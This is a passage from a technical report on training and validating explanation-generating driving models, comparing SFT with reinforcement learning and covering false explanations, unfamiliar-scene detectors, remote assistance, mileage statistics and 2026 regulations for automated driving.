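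The text got worse after GRPO by the available measures. In an automatic check, the share of scene descriptions that followed from the human ones fell from 44.8% after SFT to 37.7% after GRPO, while contradictions rose from 29.9% to 33.1%. Oh argues that the new descriptions are shorter and concentrate on hazards, which could explain why fewer of them match but is a weaker explanation for the extra contradictions. The reward did not depend on whether the descriptions were true, so there was little to stop them from getting worse.

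#### Rewarding the answers

In *DriveRX*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a general reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to answer 6,000 driving questions from DriveLM. Another language model supplied most of the reward. GPT-3.5 marked the results on DriveBench out of 100.

| Questions about | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
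| What is in the scene | 31.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| What others will do | 41.5 | 52.2 | 37.9 | 48.3 |
| What the car should do | 51.2 | 78.6 | 57.7 | 75.5 |
| How the car is behaving | 50.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 55.2 |

The model gave better answers but hardly improved at identifying what was in front of it. The largest gain was on questions about what the car should do, where GPT-4o had scored almost as well with black images. Much of that gain could therefore come from better general advice. Diao and colleagues describe DriveBench as out-of-distribution, but its questions come from DriveLM too, and fog or a damaged image does not create a new traffic situation. They also didn't train an SFT model on the same 6,000 questions, so we can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning was the better choice.

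### Whether fine-tuning can generalise

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which Chu, Zhai and colleagues published in January 2025, contributed a good deal to the belief that reinforcement learning copes better with new situations. One of their tasks was a card game in which a model combines four cards to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task. Their reinforcement learning still depended on a first round of SFT, which taught the model to answer in a usable format.

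Lin, Sang and colleagues gave the strongest reply later that year in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Using the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle, they traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never varied. A model can fit such training data without using the instructions. Varying the prompts helped SFT models handle new rules, and adding worked reasoning to the training answers improved their results on harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

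Feng and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the difference comes from which training examples each method effectively uses. This is plausible because GRPO assigns zero advantage when every answer in a group earns the same reward, while SFT learns from all its examples, including those that are too easy or wrong. Driving teams add to the difference by selecting clips for reinforcement learning. Diao and colleagues kept only scenes of middling difficulty, and NVIDIA favoured clips on which the model's own preferences disagreed with the reward. A study that compares SFT on all the data with reinforcement learning on a selected part therefore tests the selection as well as the method.

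Only some of this carries over to driving. In the card game, the prompt states the new rule and a program can check the answer. Nobody tells an explanation model that a new kind of obstacle blocks the road, and no program can determine the true reason for a car's action from a dashcam recording. Varied prompts are easy to produce and should make a model less sensitive to the wording of a question, but they don't add examples of unfamiliar obstacles such as fallen trees.

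The evidence for training on reasoning data is stronger. NVIDIA fine-tuned three versions of a small model on the same dataset and tested them on difficult scenarios, scoring each on the best of six predicted paths. The version trained only on paths had an error of 0.99 metres. Adding manoeuvre labels reduced this to 0.93, and full reasoning traces reduced it to 0.87. In closed-loop simulation, training on reasoning traces lowered the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 17% (±3 points) to 11% (±2 points). All of these gains came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Poutine's score also rose, from 7.94 to 8.12, when written explanations were added to its training, but it was 8.08 when the model also generated explanations during the test. Learning to explain may therefore improve a planner even when it doesn't use the explanation to produce its path, which fits Wagner and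 colleagues' finding that removing the text did little harm.

None of these driving studies settles the dispute, because none gives both methods the same starting model, clips and amount of training. A useful control would be to have the model generate several answers for each clip chosen for reinforcement learning, then fine-tune a copy on the answers with the highest reward. If the copy did as well on unseen scenario classes as the model trained with reinforcement learning, the gain would have come from the choice of examples. Until then, it makes sense to start with varied data whose justifications give the real cause, and to add reinforcement learning for properties that SFT can't reward, especially agreement between the explanation and the driving.

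### Matching the remedy to the failure

The retests in this table use the methods from the earlier sections. Some evidence suggests that the first two remedies and the last help with trajectories, but their effect on explanations is largely untested.

| Observed failure | Remedy to try first | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but false reason in a class the data lacks | Clips of the class with counterexamples, or stored drives for retrieval | New streets and objects in that class, then classes nobody added |
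| Same reason when the image is blank | Remove the input that gives the answer away, and add clips where the usual cue misleads | Blank images, then clips with the cause edited out |
| Right reason only some of the time | Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right cause | People, or a judge that did not supply the reward, mark the answers |
| Right explanation, different action | A reward for agreement between text and path | Coherence under different rules, with the truth of the reason scored separately |
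| Car doesn't recover from its own errors | Closed-loop training, or a teacher trained that way | Closed-loop driving in a simulator not used for training |

Every retest should also include familiar scenarios, since Poutine and LaViPlan both got worse somewhere while their main scores improved.

To find out whether a remedy helps with unfamiliar traffic in general, developers need to test the model on scenario classes they used neither to train it nor to choose the remedy, perhaps animals on the road or a police officer directing traffic. If they have added 500 examples of blocked roads to the training data, a test on other blocked roads shows only whether the model now handles blocked roads, which are no longer an unfamiliar class.

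Oh's safety score of 0.64 is probably a little too high because it is the best of three mixes measured on the same unusual scenes. Developers can avoid this problem by dividing their scenario classes into three groups before they start: one for training, one for comparing remedies, and one to use only after they have chosen a version.

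## Deciding whether to deploy

A model that passes its retests will still give some false explanations, and whether a developer can accept them depends on what people will use them for. If a car stops for a fallen tree but the explanation given is a red light, a passenger may be puzzled for a minute, while an engineer who believes it may spend a week fixing the wrong part of the system.

| Use | What the text has to get right | Evidence to ask for |
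|---|---|---|
| Passenger information | what is happening in the scene | accuracy on unseen scenes, and trials with passengers |
| Engineering diagnosis | the system's own reason, even a mistaken one | reruns of the drive without the stated cause |
| Accident investigation | the system's own reason at that moment | the same reruns, plus a stored record of the text, sensor data and software version |
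| Text that steers the car | the right action | closed-loop driving, with altered text to check that the car responds |

Investigators need the text that the model generated at the time, because running the model again on the recording can produce a different sentence. If the stored sentences come from a model separate from the one that drives the car, the company should state in its deployment approval that they are for passengers and are not a record of the car's reasons.

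### Effects on drivers and passengers

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations could correct a safety driver's beliefs about a real car. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over if it drives unsafely. The car's planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It generated several possible paths, scored each on how closely it resembled human driving, and chose the highest-scoring one.

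The researchers replaced the planner's final layer with CW-Net, which assigns probabilities to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", then calculates each path's score from those probabilities alone. In simulation, the replacement changed driving performance by less than 1%. The driver saw the probabilities on a dashboard display.

At one location the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and engaged self-driving again, the car drove on.

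At another location, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The explanation misdescribed the road, but it apparently matched the planner's reason for stopping.

In the third situation, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging self-driving at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because a later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate set of built-in rules had stopped the car. CW-Net's explanations are faithful to the planner, so they could not explain a stop made by those rules.

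The names of the concepts also need checking. On held-out data, CW-Net had a precision of 23%, so the concepts it assigned to scenes usually didn't match the human labels. The concept values determine the path whether or not their names fit the scene.

Kenny and colleagues ran the road tests on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver and two other people in the car. They then presented the same events online to 120 people. Those who received CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken beliefs than those who received generic explanations, averaging 3.37 versus 5.46. So explanations can change people's minds, but the researchers didn't test whether a wrong explanation would do so as easily.

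In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested wrong explanations on 232 people, using videos of simulated drives. Each drive had three versions with the same correct driving. In one, the car explained its action accurately, for example by saying it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, it gave a wrong reason and also misdescribed its action, for example as merging right.

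| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because the driving was the same. It may be reasonable, since a passenger who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has some reason to doubt what the car detects. But if a separate describer wrote the sentence, the mistake is weak evidence about the driving, and a poor describer could make passengers distrust a good driving system.

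Confidence fell further when the misdescribed action would have caused a crash had the car taken it. This suggests that testers should weight errors by their possible consequences as well as count them. Describing a car as "turning left" when it is going straight on is a worse error at a junction with oncoming traffic than on an empty road.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of an occasional error. Two thirds of the explanations were wrong, and each participant watched all three versions of the same scene, which made the errors easy to notice. Participants were 23.6 years old on average, and the researchers recruited some of them from a pool of students. They also rated videos without being at risk or having to take control.

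Errors that people don't notice may be more dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, warns that drivers may supervise a system less as it gets better. A confident but false explanation could make this worse when the driver can't easily check it, such as at night.

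Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a driver's takeover from the car usually lasts only a few seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a ten-word explanation takes four seconds, so the car should first tell the driver to take over and give the reason afterwards. Neither Kenny's nor Kaufman's team measured how a false explanation affects a real takeover, so developers whose cars hand control back to a driver need to test this themselves.

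### Detecting unfamiliar scenes while driving

One way to prevent false explanations is to detect that a scene is unfamiliar before the model explains it. Three common methods measure how unusual the scene is, how much several models disagree about it, or how many causes the model can't rule out.

#### Embedding distance

An encoder condenses each scene into a list of numbers called an embedding. The detector measures how far a new embedding x lies from those of the training scenes, often with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

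d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average training embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated entries, brightness with a standard deviation of 10 and obstacle height with a standard deviation of 1. A scene that is 20 units brighter than average has d² = (20/10)² = 4. A scene whose obstacle is 5 units higher than average has d² = (5/1)² = 25. With a threshold of 9, only the second scene raises an alarm.

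The method misses an unfamiliar scene if the encoder places it among familiar ones, for example by grouping a fallen tree with traffic queues. It can also flag something harmless, such as a new advert on the side of a bus.

#### Ensemble disagreement

Another detector trains several models from different starting weights and compares their answers. If p₁, …, p_M are the probabilities that M models assign to the possible causes, and p̄ is their average, a common measure of disagreement is

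H(p̄) − (1/M) × (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))

where H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many causes. Suppose one model gives "red light" 90% and "obstacle" 10%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% for each cause, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both models gave each cause 50%, the disagreement would be zero, because they would be equally unsure in the same way.

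The disagreement is also zero if both models assign "red light" a 90% probability at a fallen tree. This can easily happen when they were trained on the same clips and learned the same shortcut. An ensemble needs several times as much computing power as a single model, which is expensive in a car.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible causes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs a calibration set, meaning scenes that the model did not train on and whose causes are known.

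1. For each of n calibration scenes, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 scenes, this is the 950th smallest score.
3. For a new scene, include every cause whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the set of possible causes contains both "red light" and "obstacle", the system can withhold the reason. The guarantee that the set contains the true cause 95% of the time holds when the new scene and the calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A scene from a new city or an unfamiliar class breaks this condition. The guarantee also covers only the average over all scenes. If 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the set could miss the true cause in all of those scenes and still contain it 95% of the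 time overall. The set can never contain "fallen tree" if that is missing from the list of causes.

The same ranking can set the alarm threshold for a distance or disagreement detector. Developers choose the level that 98% of familiar calibration scenes stay below, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2% while conditions stay the same. A change in conditions, such as the first snowfall, could raise that rate sharply. This calibration doesn't measure the detector's sensitivity, the share of unfamiliar scenes it catches. Developers can measure sensitivity only on unfamiliar scenes they already have, such as scenes from classes they held out of training.

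All these methods are likely to miss scenes that look familiar to the model, which are also the scenes where it is most likely to give a familiar but false reason. Testers should therefore run the detector and the explanation model on the same unseen scenes and count the false explanations that the detector doesn't flag.

#### False alarms

Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a million scenes there are 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches 950. It also raises 19,980 false alarms among the 999,000 familiar scenes. The share of alarms that are right is

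950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%

If the car assesses a scene every ten seconds, it will raise seven or eight alarms an hour, but only about one correct alarm every three hours. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would make 49% of alarms correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the familiar scenes produce almost all the alarms.

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, both will fire on 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 0.04% of familiar ones, so 69% of joint alarms will be right. But detectors that share a camera and encoder will often make the same mistakes.

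A detector with many false alarms can still help developers find unfamiliar scenes to study. About 45 of every 1,000 scenes that raise an alarm will be unfamiliar, compared with about one of every 1,000 scenes chosen at random.

### What to do after an alarm

Withholding the explanation is the least disruptive response, since a false alarm means only that the passenger misses one sentence. The car can still use its control signals to announce its action, for example "We are stopping", without guessing at the reason. This doesn't make the driving any safer, because the car will still hit any obstacle it was about to hit.

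Slowing down gives the car more time. Once the brakes are on, a car decelerating at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 6 metres from 30. But a car that slows sharply seven or eight times an hour would annoy passengers and might cause rear-end collisions, so developers need far fewer false alarms for slowing down than for withholding an explanation.

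The car can also stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stationary in a state that reduces the risk of a crash. But choosing where to stop requires understanding the scene, and the alarm is a sign that the system may not understand it. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station would make matters worse.

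Remote staff may be able to help a stopped car. Under the EU regulation, a remote intervention operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may also ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour. At that speed, moving 50 metres takes 30 seconds. The operator may not drive the vehicle, so the automated system still has to steer it through the scene that caused the problem.

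Remote staff should look at the camera images before they read the explanation. If they first read "waiting for a red light" when the car has actually stopped at a fallen tree, they may leave it waiting there.

They can also become overloaded when many cars meet the same unusual situation. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average this keeps about eight people busy. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the fleet needs 100 people.

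Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left traffic signals dark and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. According to Waymo's account a few days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at once that slow replies added to the congestion. This suggests a shortage of remote help, and the account contains no evidence that fine-tuning was to blame. A test with one car at one dark signal would have missed the problem.

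Cars can also fail after stopping correctly. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after a report that one of its cars in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while children were getting off. Waymo issued a software recall in December. By then, the Austin school district had reported that Waymo cars were still passing stopped buses after an earlier software update. In a case like the one in Atlanta, the explanation "stopping for a school bus" would have been true at first but useless once the car started to drive around the bus. These reports don't establish what part training played, but they show that a test should continue until the car has dealt with the whole situation, and that testers should repeat it after every fix.

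### What mileage can show

Counting deaths per mile seems like the obvious way to judge a driving system, but it takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system has the same rate r, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). Setting this to 5% gives

m = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

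A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would need ten years to cover the required test distance of about 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Developers will have changed the software many times by then, so the early miles may provide little evidence about the current version.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for many services. It covers motorway driving, drunk drivers and old cars, whereas a robotaxi may drive only in a city at moderate speeds. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same roads at the same times.

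Road testing also takes a long time to cover unusual situations. If a car meets a fully blocked road once every 10,000 miles, a 100,000-mile road test will include about ten. Even if the car handles all ten correctly, its failure rate on blocked roads could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence, developers need 299 encounters without a failure. That would take about three million miles of driving, so they have to run most of these tests in a simulator or on a test track.

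A restricted ODD reduces the number of scenario classes to test. A daytime shuttle on mapped streets, for example, doesn't need tests of motorway junctions or snow at night. But the system still has to detect when it is about to leave the ODD.

Developers can then release the system in stages. They can first run the explanation model in cars without showing its text to anyone inside, while reviewers grade a sample of its output. They might next show the text to passengers in a few cars with safety drivers, and later remove the safety drivers.

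Each stage should be long enough to reveal the problems it is meant to catch. A problem that occurs on average once every 50,000 miles has an 86% chance of appearing in 100,000 miles of driving, but only an 18% chance in 10,000 miles. When checking explanations, developers also need to review the alarms separately, because a random sample would contain very few unfamiliar scenes.

### Standards and law in late 2026

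In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes the package's two parts. The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide separately whether to put it into national law. Both cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD), including systems that ask a driver to take over when the vehicle leaves it.

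The binding regulation is not in force yet. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

The rules require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management and choice of scenarios, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely more on this process than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

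Draft text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their choice. That flexibility makes sense because the systems vary so much, but two companies could meet the same rule with evidence of very different strength. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director calls the rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

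The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles cover vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no more overall risk than a human-driven vehicle in similar conditions. Their scenarios must include critical ones, such as unexpected and very unlikely conditions, which could well include a fallen tree.

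EU rules also limit how many vehicles a company can register. Draft recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, put the limit at 1,500 per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the limit for automated valet parking.

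The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the UN template, which the agency could adopt in full, in part or not at all. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident-reporting requirements for three years in a less burdensome form. These reports cover crashes, so they would not reveal a false explanation on a trip without a crash. Each state decides whether driverless cars may operate on its roads.

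In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard of careful and competent human driving. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

Four technical standards can help a company build its safety case, though they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that mistakes a photograph for a road |
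| ISO 34502 | choosing and using scenarios to evaluate safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | building and assessing a safety case for an autonomous product |

These standards mainly cover whether the vehicle behaves safely. A false explanation is relevant to them when it could cause harm, for example if the text steers the car or persuades a driver not to take over. The UN rules are similar. The main requirements listed by NHTSA include safe interaction between the user and the system, and UN News adds a device that stores safety-relevant data. Neither list requires explanations to be true. A company could therefore meet the listed requirements with a describer that gives passengers false but harmless reasons, so it will have to set its own standard for explanations.

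### A decision record

A decision record sets out this standard in a form that other people can check. The example below is for an invented service with 12 shuttles in a port district. Its ODD covers a set of mapped streets in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A separate describer generates the explanations for passengers.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction | Approval ends if |
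|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human | No failures in 300 varied closed-loop trials for each of nine scenario classes; 40,000 miles with safety drivers | Far too few miles to estimate the risk of death; simulator results may not transfer | Safety drivers stay on board | A shuttle causes an injury or passes a stopped school bus |
| The describer gives true reasons in familiar traffic | People marked 600 explanations from new streets and accepted 582 | All recordings date from summer | Text is for passengers only, and staff may not cite it as the shuttle's reason | More than 5% of a monthly sample are false |
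| Passengers rarely hear false reasons in unfamiliar traffic | In 300 scenes from held-out classes, 108 reasons were false, and the detector silenced 96 of them | No tests of classes that nobody listed | After an alarm, the shuttle announces only its action | A passenger acts on a false reason and is put at risk |
| False alarms do not disrupt the service | 2% false alarms in 50,000 familiar scenes | Snow or low winter sun may raise the rate | An alarm never stops the shuttle by itself | False alarms exceed 10% in any week |
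| Remote staff can cope when every shuttle calls at once | In a drill, three people answered all 12 calls within a minute | No drill with the mobile network down | No more than 12 shuttles; service stops when signals lose power | A shuttle blocks a junction for more than two minutes |

In the third row, the detector missed 15 of the 300 unfamiliar scenes, and the describer gave a false reason in 12 of those 15. The describer gave a false reason in 108 of the 300 scenes overall, so about five of the 15 would be expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. The detector is more likely to miss scenes that the describer gets wrong, so developers should work on those scenes first.

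The company approves a three-month trial of this software version on these streets, with safety drivers. If it retrains either model, adds a street or wants to remove the safety drivers, it must complete a new record.
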